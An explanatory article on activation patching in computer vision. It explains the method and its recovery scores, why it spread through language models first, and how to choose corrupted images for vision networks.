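# Activation patching in computer vision: why it is less studied than in language models and what has been tried

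## What activation patching is and what can be patched in an image network

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a particular output. Each layer of a network produces a set of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the activations, then runs it on a second input and replaces one activation with its saved value. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, that activation carries information that the answer depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside trained networks.

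Activation patching is a standard tool for language models. Image network researchers adopted it later and use it less, partly because swapping one word for another has no obvious equivalent in a photograph, and partly because two photographs rarely have matching content in the same positions.

The word "patch" is ambiguous here. In computer vision, a patch is one of the small squares of pixels into which some networks cut an image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) has an instruction that begins "Patch the activation of the empty patches", where the verb refers to the intervention and the noun to the squares. From here on, "patching" always means the intervention. A square of pixels is an "image square", and the vector that a network carries for that square is an "image token".

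### Three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the procedure as "causal tracing" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They credit Vig and colleagues (2020) with applying causal mediation analysis to such questions earlier. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Geiger and colleagues (2021) with another precursor, "interchange interventions", which replace an activation on one input with its value on another.

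Meng and colleagues made their second input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the subject of the sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend swapping the subject for a similar one instead. In their example the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the other sentence is "The Colosseum is in". The experiment then takes three runs:

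1. In the **clean run** the model processes the Eiffel Tower sentence, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the **corrupted run** it processes the Colosseum sentence, and the researcher records the output, which should favour "Rome". (Nothing is wrong with this sentence. It counts as corrupted only because it does not produce the behaviour under study.)
3. In the **patched run** it processes the Colosseum sentence again, but at one chosen layer and position the researcher pastes in the activation from the clean run. Every later layer computes as usual from the mixed state.

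If the patched run outputs "Paris", the pasted activation held enough information about the landmark to change the answer. The researcher then repeats this for every other layer and position of interest to map where the information is.

The map depends on the two sentences lining up. Language models process tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Zhang and Nanda replace key tokens only with a sequence of equal length. So although the Colosseum sentence is one word shorter, "is" and "in" fall at the same positions in both runs, as do the last tokens of the two names.

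Activation patching doesn't show how a model processes what the two inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the prompt finds those that process language. Neither finds a component that only registers that the next word should be a place, even if the model relies on it heavily.

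### The recovery score

Models produce a raw score, the logit, for each possible answer before they convert the scores into probabilities. A common measure is the logit difference: here, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". To compare one patch with another, researchers put it on a fixed scale:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

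Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The recovery score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch reversed half of the drop caused by changing the landmark. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full recovery. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes both the logit difference and this normalisation as standard. An image classifier also outputs logits, so the same formula works with the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit.

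Scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for the same kind of measure. A component gets a negative score if it pushes the output further from the clean answer than the corrupted input did.

A middling recovery score can mislead, because the logit difference can rise just because the wrong answer's logit falls. For example, a patch that carries no information about the Eiffel Tower could damage the model until all its logits are equal. The logit difference would then be 0, and the recovery score would be 2/6, or a third. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits. They still prefer the logit difference to probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

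Meng and colleagues used probabilities. Their noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points, a recovery of about 0.47.

### Restoring and disrupting

Activations can be patched in either direction. A restoring patch puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and a disrupting patch puts corrupted activations into the clean run. Researchers call these "denoising" and "noising", but those words already mean something else for image generators. The two directions can give very different results.

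In a made-up example of AND logic, a classifier outputs "cat" only when component A detects pointed ears and component B detects whiskers. The clean image shows a cat, and the corrupted image shows a dog, for which both components are off. Disrupting either component alone removes the answer "cat", so disruptive patching identifies both. Restoring patches identify neither, because restoring one component has no effect while the other is still off.

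If the classifier instead outputs "cat" when it detects either ears or whiskers, restoring A is enough to bring "cat" back. Disrupting A doesn't change the output, because B still signals whiskers. In this case, only the restoring patch reveals the components.

A restoring patch tests sufficiency, or whether an activation is enough to bring the behaviour back in an otherwise corrupted run. A disrupting patch tests necessity, or whether the behaviour survives the loss of that activation. The two are easy to reverse, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes them correctly in its text but swaps them in a figure caption.

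An activation can also be "sufficient" to restore the whole answer even if earlier components did the key computation, because an activation saved late in the clean run already contains the results of all the clean layers before it. In the extreme case, restoring the last vector before the output gives a score of 1 in any network, but this doesn't show how the network reached its answer.

Redundancy makes it harder to test whether a component is necessary. In some language models, other attention heads take over when a researcher disables an important one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backup heads make up for about 70% of the lost effect. A disrupting patch would still show the remaining 30%, but the component would look much less important than it is.

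### The parts of an image network

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. The channels of one layer, stacked together, form its feature map, and a cell is the set of numbers at one grid position across all the channels. A layer with a 7 × 7 grid and 512 channels therefore has 49 cells and 25,088 numbers. Patching a cell replaces everything the layer computed about one part of the image, while patching a channel replaces the response to one filter everywhere. One can also patch a single number or a block of neighbouring cells.

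Each cell depends on a region of the image rather than a single pixel. This region grows with depth, so a late cell at the position of the dog's ear may also depend on the grass behind it. A change to one cell also spreads gradually through the layers. With 3 × 3 filters, it reaches up to nine cells in the next layer and up to 25 in the one after.

A vision transformer (ViT) is closer to a language model, and most of the language-model procedure carries over. The ViT cuts the image into a grid of squares, turns each square into a vector, called an image token, and adds information about its position. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 image tokens. Many vision transformers add a class token (CLS), an extra vector that belongs to no square and from which the network computes its classification. With the class token there are 197 vectors,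 and every layer updates all of them.

Each layer makes two kinds of update. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head assigns weights to the other tokens and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token separately. Both write their results into the token's running vector, the residual stream. A researcher can patch any of these:

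- the residual stream of one token at one layer, which replaces everything the network has accumulated there
- the output of one attention head, at one token or at all of them
- the output of one MLP layer, again at one token or at all
- the class token, which needs no matching between positions, since it has the same role in every image

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the residual stream first, then moving to attention heads and smaller units once a region looks promising. The most fine-grained version they describe, path patching, lets a patched component affect only one chosen later component, which separates direct influence from influence that passes through other components.

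A patched activation spreads faster through attention than through convolution. A change to one image token can reach all 196 others, counting the class token, in the next layer. Positions in the 14 × 14 grid are also less comparable across images than they look. Every image has a token 57, but it may hold an eye in one photograph and sky in another.

### Ablation, probing and masking

In ablation, the researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and observes how the output changes. This needs no second image, but it erases everything the activation carried, so a drop in the "cat" score could come from losing the ears, the lighting or the fact that the picture shows an animal. Patching from a well-chosen second image changes only what differs between the two images. Zeros and averages can also put the network into states that no real input produces, an objection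 that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes to Chan and colleagues (2022). Patching can do this too when the patched activation fits badly with the rest of the run, but its values come from a real input.

Probing examines a network's activations without changing them. The researcher saves activations from many images and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the images from those activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

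Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a plain grid, then compared what probes could decode from it with what patching changed. By the middle layers, a probe on the class token recovered the count with over 90% accuracy. Yet copying the class token from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image changed the answer only in the final layers. Final-layer probes on the object tokens also passed 90%, but patching those tokens there had no effect. The study used a single model and artificial images, with 20 image pairs for the patching, but it still shows that a probe's accuracy can't be treated as a measure of causal importance.

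Masking the input is an older causal test in computer vision. Researchers cover part of the image with grey, run the classifier again and measure how far the score drops. Covering an ear, for example, changes every activation that depends on those pixels, in every layer, so the test shows that the ear affects the score but not where in the network this happens. Activation patching instead leaves the image unchanged and alters one internal state at one layer.

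### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. For example, a vision transformer that cuts a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel squares represents the image as 197 vectors. If it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, patching every head at every position would take 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 runs for one pair of images.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed an approximation that estimates all of these effects together. Let $a$ be an activation and $m$ the output measure, for example the logit difference. For a restoring patch,

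$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The bracketed term is the change the patch would make to the activation. The derivative is the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with small changes in each number of the activation. Multiplying the two and summing gives the effect the patch would have if the output measure changed linearly with the activation. For a disrupting patch, the gradient comes from the clean run and the bracketed term changes sign.

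One backward pass computes the gradient for every activation, so the whole sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. For the 28,368 runs above, the same arithmetic gives a reduction of about 7,000-fold.

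The gradient-based estimate is less accurate than a real patch because networks are nonlinear. Nanda found it good for the outputs of individual heads and bad for the residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways in which it misses important components. Attention weights saturate near 0 and 1, so the gradient there is close to zero even when the real patch would change the weight a lot. A component's direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel, so a small error in either one can bring the estimate close to zero.

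Nanda had suspected that LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector, caused the errors in attribution patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing it from GPT-2 Small did not improve the estimates. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to how the network responds after the patched component, which the curvature at that component does not predict. The error can also be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components account for 80% of it.

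These measurements all come from language models. Vision transformers have the same kind of attention, so I expect flat attention weights to hide components there too, but the size of the error in image networks has to be measured separately.

The usual safeguard is to rank the components by the estimate and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly, which Kramár and colleagues call verification. This catches components whose importance the gradient overstates, but it misses those the gradient wrongly scores near zero, because they are never patched exactly.

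## Why the method spread through language models first

Nobody appears to have published a count of activation patching papers by type of model, so the main evidence for a gap is what researchers say about their own field. Joseph (2024) wrote in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that interpretability research on language models already had strong foundations, many papers and a thriving community, while research on other kinds of data lagged behind. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) still described progress in vision as held back. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman calls the approach underexplored in multimodal models, which handle images and text together. All of these researchers were presenting a tool or method to fill the gap, so they had a reason to emphasise it.

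The open problems in the 2024 post, which Joseph wrote with Neel Nanda, are a more concrete sign. One was to find the full circuit, the set of components that together produce the answer, that a vision transformer uses to tell cats from dogs. Another was whether vision models have anything like induction heads, the attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. Language researchers had already described induction heads and published a circuit that a language model uses to work out who receives an object in a sentence.

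A search for "activation patching" would make the gap between language and vision research look larger than it is. Language researchers use several names for the method, and researchers working on convolutional networks have pasted features from one image into another since 2019 under other names.

Some of the causes researchers have proposed, such as missing software, older habits and research priorities, would only delay the method's spread to vision, so the gap with language research should close as they change. Images and the outputs of image models could remain an obstacle even if researchers had good software and plenty of interest. If so, vision experiments should cluster where the obstacle is smallest, for example on artificial images or on models that answer in words.

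### Missing tools

Joseph and colleagues blame the slower progress in vision on a lack of accessible software and of trained weights (the numbers that define a model) for researchers to download. Language researchers had both, and one of their main tools is TransformerLens, a library that gives each internal activation a standard name and lets the user read or overwrite it. Prisma adapts TransformerLens to vision transformers (ViTs). By March 2024 it supported ordinary ViTs, a video transformer and CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The project also released nine tiny ViTs for simple experiments.

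The 2024 post included a demonstration on an image containing both a cat and a dog. When Joseph patched the output of one attention head (layer 11, head 4) at the class token, the model's prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie. Whether the head has the same effect on other images was another of the open problems.

However, patching doesn't need a special library. PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks, already has hooks, functions that can save or replace a layer's output during a run. The ordinary ViTs that Prisma supported were also public before Prisma existed, so a vision researcher could have run the cat and dog experiment earlier, though it would have taken more programming.

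The order of events in language research also weakens the argument. Vig, Geiger, Meng and their colleagues had all published interventions of this kind before TransformerLens appeared later in 2022, so the library helped spread a method that already had users. Missing weights better explain the slow spread of sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features. Someone has to train a sparse autoencoder for each layer before anyone can use it, while patching needs only the original model.

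If a lack of tools was the main obstacle, patching in vision should have become more common after Prisma's release. There seem to be no published figures on this. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Prisma, because vision-language models spread over the same period and language researchers could study them with methods they already knew. Checking whether later experiments used Prisma or custom code would be more informative than counting them.

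### An older tradition in vision

Vision researchers already had several ways to look inside a network when patching became popular. Feature visualisation starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make a chosen unit respond more strongly, producing a picture that might look like fur or a wheel. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a classifier's score. From 2020, the Circuits project at OpenAI used feature visualisations and the weights between units in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, to work out how simple detectors combine into more complex ones, such as floppy-ear detectors.

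Feature visualisation suits images well. Pixels can change by small amounts, so a researcher can follow the gradient towards an image that strongly activates a unit, and people can recognise a feature such as a floppy ear at a glance. Words are discrete, which makes the same optimisation much harder for text. Language researchers therefore had fewer alternatives to swapping inputs and observing the effect.

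*Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (2024), a later post by Joseph, describes one of the newer alternatives to patching, TEXTSPAN, which Gandelsman and colleagues developed for CLIP. TEXTSPAN records an attention head's outputs over many images, then picks the text descriptions that best account for how those outputs vary, which gives each head a description in English. It works because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, and Joseph notes that the approach is not prominent in language interpretability.

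Joseph wrote this second post after joining FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, as a visiting researcher. She found that most people there were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, although the lab had worked on its own version of interpretability for some time. This is one person's impression of one lab, but it fits the idea that vision researchers had a separate tradition and felt no need for a new method.

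The weakness of this explanation is that feature visualisation, like probing, doesn't show whether the network uses what a unit detects. Joseph makes this point about a feature that responds to pies in a small version of CLIP. Without a causal test, we can't tell if the feature has any effect on whether the model recognises a pie.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Joseph's group gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, images with highlights on the region that activated a neuron. The correct description for one set was tree branches in the background, but GPT-4o described the faces and bodies of animals. A causal test can show whether the neuron matters to the output, though it doesn't supply a better description. Habit may explain why vision researchers were slow to try patching, but their existing methods didn't replace it.

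### Research priorities

Much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability came from people who wanted to make advanced AI safe and saw language models as the systems most worth understanding. People disagreed about this in the replies to the 2024 post. Joseph had argued that future general-purpose AI will handle images as well as text, so developing interpretability for other kinds of data was crucial for safety.

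One commenter thought this was a reasonable way to diversify research, but found it odd to call the work crucial when, in their view, mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. They compared the field to fusion power. The world will need fusion plants in many countries, they argued, but that isn't a good reason to study construction outside the United States before anyone has shown that a plant can work. Joseph mostly agreed, and said the comment might change how she presented the project.

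Another commenter thought some general lessons might be easier to learn from images. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are small compared with language models that do comparably impressive things, so there is less to interpret. The commenter also suspected that language researchers may miss useful concepts that nobody has named, because they tend to start with a familiar, named concept and look for the part of the model that handles it. Joseph suggested that language may be the special case, because it already divides the world into categories that people understand.

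A third participant defended the work as a way to understand how models operate, and said interpretability had explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A sceptic doubted this, and another participant also found in-context learning confusing. The sceptical side argued that useful research should beat existing methods at a specific task, at least in a test setting, and that mechanistic interpretability almost never had.

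The fusion argument supports concentrating on one domain until the method proves useful. It doesn't show that the domain should be language, and the comment about smaller models is a reason to consider images instead. Still, people already working on language models who accepted the argument had little reason to switch.

Priorities of this kind can't explain the choices of vision researchers who never shared them. Joseph describes FAIR as known for its work on images and video, and for disliking language model research more than is usual in the industry. FAIR therefore had good reason to try patching on images, so unfamiliarity with the method is a better explanation in its case.

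### Inputs without words

Text is already divided into units that carry meaning. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 tokens, and replacing one landmark's name with another produces an ordinary sentence with little else changed.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Changing one number makes no visible difference, and changing many at random produces static. To turn a cat into a dog, a researcher has to change the ears, muzzle, fur and outline together, and probably the shadow too, and then work out which of these changes caused the effect.

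It is also unclear what any one part of an image represents. In Joseph's example, a yellow area on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". If a researcher replaces it with a red area and the classification changes, the network may have responded to the colour or to the species. Rudman attributes the slow progress in multimodal models to a lack of effective ways to corrupt images, and introduces a scheme called NOTICE to provide one.

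However, causal tracing began with random noise rather than word swaps, and researchers can add noise to image tokens too. So the lack of visual words can't have prevented vision researchers from copying the original experiment. It only made it harder for them to switch from noise to swaps, a switch that Zhang and Nanda later recommended.

Researchers can also create images in which only one property differs. Huang and Chang did this with black shapes on a plain grid. Joseph suggested using dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with controlled positions and sizes, and CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes with coloured objects. With a renderer, a researcher can make a red cube blue without changing the camera or lighting. In one way this is better than a word swap, because two landmark names may also differ in length and in how often the model saw them in training.

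Rendered images are less realistic than photographs, and a network may process a rendered cube differently from a crowded photograph. Language researchers can often write a controlled pair of natural sentences in a few minutes, while vision researchers have to work harder to make image pairs that are both controlled and realistic. This difficulty will probably last, although better image editing could reduce it.

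The commenter who hoped to learn from unnamed concepts saw many skills in an image generator's output that were hard to put into words. Such skills are difficult to study with patching because a researcher needs two inputs that differ in the skill and little else, which is hard to arrange when nobody can describe the skill.

### Differences inside the transformer

Joseph describes vision and language models as having very similar architectures, but says some familiar techniques from language interpretability break when applied to vision. One reason is that every token in an ordinary ViT can take information from every other token, while in most current language models a token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens.

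The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" both begin with "The". Later words can't affect that token, so its activations are identical in both runs at every layer, and a patching map shows exactly zero effect there. The researcher knows in advance which positions can't matter and can use them to check the code. This check doesn't work in a ViT, because even the token for an area of sky that looks the same in both images may carry information about the animal below it.

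Attention in both directions makes the map harder to read but doesn't prevent patching. It also doesn't strictly separate image models from language models, since BERT, an older language model, uses it too, and some image generators produce tokens in order as language models do.

Researchers must also choose the size of the image squares. Joseph notes that smaller squares improve accuracy but require more computation. The model in the 2024 post had 50 tokens, including the class token. A model with 197 tokens has almost four times as many positions to patch, and each of its attention heads compares about 15 times as many pairs of tokens. An ear that fits within one large square may cover several small ones, so patching a single token may no longer transfer the whole ear.

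Vision transformers also differ in their training. Some learn to label images, some learn to match images with captions, and others learn from images without labels. Joseph suggests that different training objectives may produce different internal structures, but treats this as an open question. If they do, researchers will have to test a patching result separately in each kind of model. Language models vary too, but most are trained to predict the next token.

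### Outputs without answers

A recovery score depends on an output measure such as the logit difference, and a language model can provide one for many different questions. By changing the prompt, a researcher can test which parts of the model retrieve a landmark's city or its country.

Many image models produce only an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole image. CLIP's image encoder and DINO, a model trained on unlabelled images, both work this way. An embedding has no number for "cat", so the researcher has to construct a score for it.

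For CLIP this is fairly easy, because it also has a text encoder. Let $v$ be the image embedding, and let $t_{\text{cat}}$ and $t_{\text{dog}}$ be the embeddings of two captions. A suitable measure is

$$m = \cos(v, t_{\text{cat}}) - \cos(v, t_{\text{dog}})$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose $m$ is 0.08 for the clean image, −0.08 for the corrupted image and 0.02 after the patch. The recovery score is (0.02 + 0.08) / (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.625. The result depends on the captions as well as the patch, so the researcher should check that other reasonable captions give a similar score.

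DINO has no text encoder. As a workaround, Joseph describes training a small network, called an adapter, to translate DINO embeddings into CLIP embeddings, which researchers can then compare with captions. The adapter inherits CLIP's biases. It may also ignore some difference between two DINO embeddings, in which case a patch that restores that difference will score zero even though it changed DINO's output.

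The shortage of output measures can't explain why researchers didn't do more activation patching on image classifiers, because classifiers produce logits directly. Joseph's cat and dog demonstration used a classifier with 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it didn't need a specially constructed output. It patched the class token, so it didn't need a way to match positions between images either. Such experiments were possible well before Prisma.

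Classifier logits have limits too. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds and has no single category for them. Suppose a patch makes the network detect a dog, but raises the score for a German shepherd instead of a Border collie. The difference between the Border collie and tabby logits might not reflect the effect, so the researcher may need to combine the scores for many breeds. A classifier also performs only the task it was trained for. To study counting, Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count.

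The classifier's final step can also label individual parts of an image. Joseph applied it to every image token, although training had used it only on the class token. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the tokens over the cat mostly gave "cat" and those over the toilet gave "toilet". The results were much worse in earlier layers, and Joseph warned that they might be misleading because layers may encode information differently. In the final layer, however, a researcher could use these scores to see which parts of the image an activation patch had affected.

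Some image models have a clearer target than language models do. An image autoencoder compresses a picture and reconstructs it, so the correct output is the original picture. The commenter who favoured image research pointed out that nobody knows the ideal logits for a language model. But pixel accuracy is a poor measure for many patching experiments. If a patch turns a reconstructed cat into a dog, pixel error measures how much the picture changed, but the researcher needs another measure to detect that the animal is now a dog.

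## Choosing the corrupted image

A patch can transfer only what differs between the two runs, so the corrupted image largely determines what an experiment measures. It should meet three conditions:

1. It removes the behaviour. If the network still answers "dog" for the corrupted image, a patch has nothing to restore, and the recovery score divides by a number close to zero.
2. It changes only the property under study. If the lawn changes along with the dog, the patch may transfer either.
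3. It resembles the images in the network's training data. A network may process a very unusual image in an unusual way, and the patching map will then describe that instead of normal processing.

Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum easily meets all three requirements because it changes the answer but not the question, and the new sentence is just as ordinary. The swap also provides a specific wrong answer for the logit difference. Because random noise doesn't, Zhang and Nanda scored their noise experiments with the wrong answer from the swapped sentence.

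### Noise and name swaps in language models

Zhang and Nanda compared the two corruptions, noise and swaps. Their noise had an average of zero and three times the spread of the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. For the swaps, they built 145 pairs of factual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found their peak, but with swaps the peak almost disappeared. Across several window sizes (the number of layers restored together), the noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak.

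A second experiment suggests a reason. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". It relies on attention heads called name movers, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. On normal sentences like this, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the correct answer became "John", and the heads attended to that name in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave the correct name a weight of 0.26 and the other name 0.21.

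Zhang and Nanda then restored another group of heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This gave full recovery after a swap (a score of 1.04) but about half after noise (0.49). They suspect that the noise also damaged other inputs to the name movers, which restoring these heads couldn't repair.

They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did. They still prefer swaps but accept noise when the tokens don't line up or no similar token exists, and photographs often have both problems.

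Which word is changed also matters. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the other two names revealed all three with almost every technique tested. Similarly, a corrupted image that alters a dog's head may reveal different components from one that alters its legs.

### The options for images

For a network that recognises a dog in a photograph, the main options compare roughly as follows. The entries are expectations rather than measurements, and the rest of this section gives the evidence for them.

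| Corrupted image | Removes "dog"? | Changes only the animal? | Resembles training images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the embeddings | If strong enough | No | No |
| Black area over the dog | Usually | Adds edges and a shape | No |
| Blur | Only if heavy | No | Partly |
| Greyscale | Rarely | No, and it keeps the animal | Mostly |
| Dog removed and background filled in | Yes | Nearly | If the filling is good |
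| Dog repainted as a cat | Yes | Nearly | If the painting is good |
| Photograph of a cat in a similar place | Yes | No | Yes |

No choice of corrupted image clearly meets all three conditions. A second photograph is realistic but differs from the original in many ways. An edited copy of the original differs in fewer ways but may contain traces of the editing.

### Noise on image embeddings

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted the noise method to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. BLIP's image encoder turns an image into 577 embeddings. A question encoder then processes the question, and its text tokens take in information from the image embeddings through cross-attention. An answer decoder produces the answer.

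The experiment used questions such as "What is the color of the animal?" because BLIP answered 80% of colour questions correctly, compared with 26% of location questions and 3% of counting questions. Many counting answers were marked wrong only because BLIP wrote digits instead of words. Palit and colleagues corrupted all 577 embeddings and restored one text token at one layer of the question encoder or answer decoder. They didn't patch the image encoder, so the results concern how BLIP uses visual information after encoding it.

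Their noise was also different from Zhang and Nanda's. Instead of adding random numbers to the embeddings, they multiplied the embeddings by them:

$$E^* = \epsilon E, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \nu)$$

Here $E$ is the clean embedding and $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise. They tried values of $\nu$ from 0.1 to 30 on 200 examples and chose 5, to avoid noise so weak that patching became trivial or so strong that restoration became impossible. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, about 42% of the multipliers are negative, so the noise often reverses an embedding's sign as well as changing its size, which produces inputs far from anything in BLIP's training.

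The paper describes drawing the noise once for each image and applying it to every embedding. This shared noise may preserve some differences between image squares that separate noise for each square would destroy, so it is hard to say exactly which information the corruption removed.

Only the final layer of the question encoder had a large effect, while the last three layers of the answer decoder had the clearest effects. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP might process the image and the question separately until the end, or that the final layers might override weaker contributions from earlier ones.

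The architecture makes the second explanation plausible. The question encoder has cross-attention in many layers, so after a researcher restores a token at layer 3, later layers still attend to the corrupted image and can overwrite the restored information before it reaches the answer. Restoring a token at the final layer avoids this because no encoder layers follow it. A peak at the final layer could therefore appear even if BLIP normally combines the image and the question much earlier.

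Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that noise corruption is highly sensitive to the noise level. Palit and colleagues found that stronger noise didn't always reduce performance further, and left the reason as an open question.

Researchers still use noise because it is easy to apply and needs no second image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that added noise of three standard deviations to every image token in four families of vision-language models. The noise reduced accuracy to chance, which satisfies the first condition but not the other two.

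Unusual inputs can also change which route a model uses. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) disrupted the usual route for visual information by patching from corrupted inputs. The models switched to another route and still performed the task. A researcher who used only corrupted inputs might mistake this backup route for the usual one.

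### Masking and missingness bias

Masking changes only a chosen region of the image, so it seems more precise than noise. But a black square also introduces its own colour, shape and sharp edges, and a network can respond to all of them.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed 16 × 16 pixel squares from photographs and compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They painted the squares black for the ResNet, but for the transformer they deleted the corresponding image tokens and kept the remaining tokens' original position information.

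In one example, the ResNet's predictions for a masked image of a flatworm included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. The transformer predicted "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug". Across many images, masking shifted the ResNet's predictions towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original one.

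This bias could distort a patching experiment. If a researcher blacks out scattered squares in an image of a dog, the classifier may label it "crossword puzzle". A patch that weakens the response to the black squares could then raise the score for "dog" without transferring information about dogs. The researcher would wrongly take the recovery score as evidence that the patched component recognises dogs, when it had only responded to the mask.

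Other colours don't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues found similar results with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. They also tested LIME, a method that repeatedly hides regions of an image to estimate how much each one contributes to the prediction. The regions it ranked as most important for the ResNet agreed across eight mask colours only slightly more than random selections would.

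Training the ResNet on images with half their squares missing greatly reduced the bias, but it also produced a different network, whose internal mechanisms may differ from the original's.

Deleting tokens is a better option for transformers. ViT-S showed much less bias than the ResNet even with black squares, and deleting the tokens reduced it further. However, a deleted token leaves no vector in the corrupted run for a patch to replace. A researcher can still patch the class token or the remaining image tokens, but can't directly restore the missing ones without putting them back into the sequence.

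A blank image avoids the pattern of squares and can be a useful target for transplanted image regions, but it removes the whole scene as well as the dog.

### Blur and greyscale

Blur avoids the hard edges of a mask. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends blurring and inpainting (filling a region with newly generated content) as good candidates for erasing information. Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced missingness bias in the ResNet but didn't eliminate it. They could also still roughly identify the subject of some images after blurring them completely. If the network can do the same, the corrupted run may keep much of the behaviour.

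Heavier blur solves this but fails the second condition, because it removes the texture of the grass and the outline of the fence along with the dog's ears. A patch may then raise the dog's score by restoring fine detail in general. *Where To Look?* (2026) compares blur with diffusion-based corruption in image encoders and reports that the choice of corruption can also affect the measured result.

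Blur is a suitable corruption when the study is about image damage itself. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) investigates where in an image encoder a correction could repair the effects of poor image quality. It tests 15 kinds of severe damage, with 100 images for each. For every damaged image, it replaces one attention or MLP output at a time, across all tokens, with the activations from the undamaged copy.

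In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, restoring the encoder's first MLP recovered most of the loss from blur and digital damage. This means that a perfect correction at that point would repair most of the damage, not that the first MLP recognises the objects in the picture. As a check on the set-up, restoring the entire output of a block brought back the clean score exactly, as it should.

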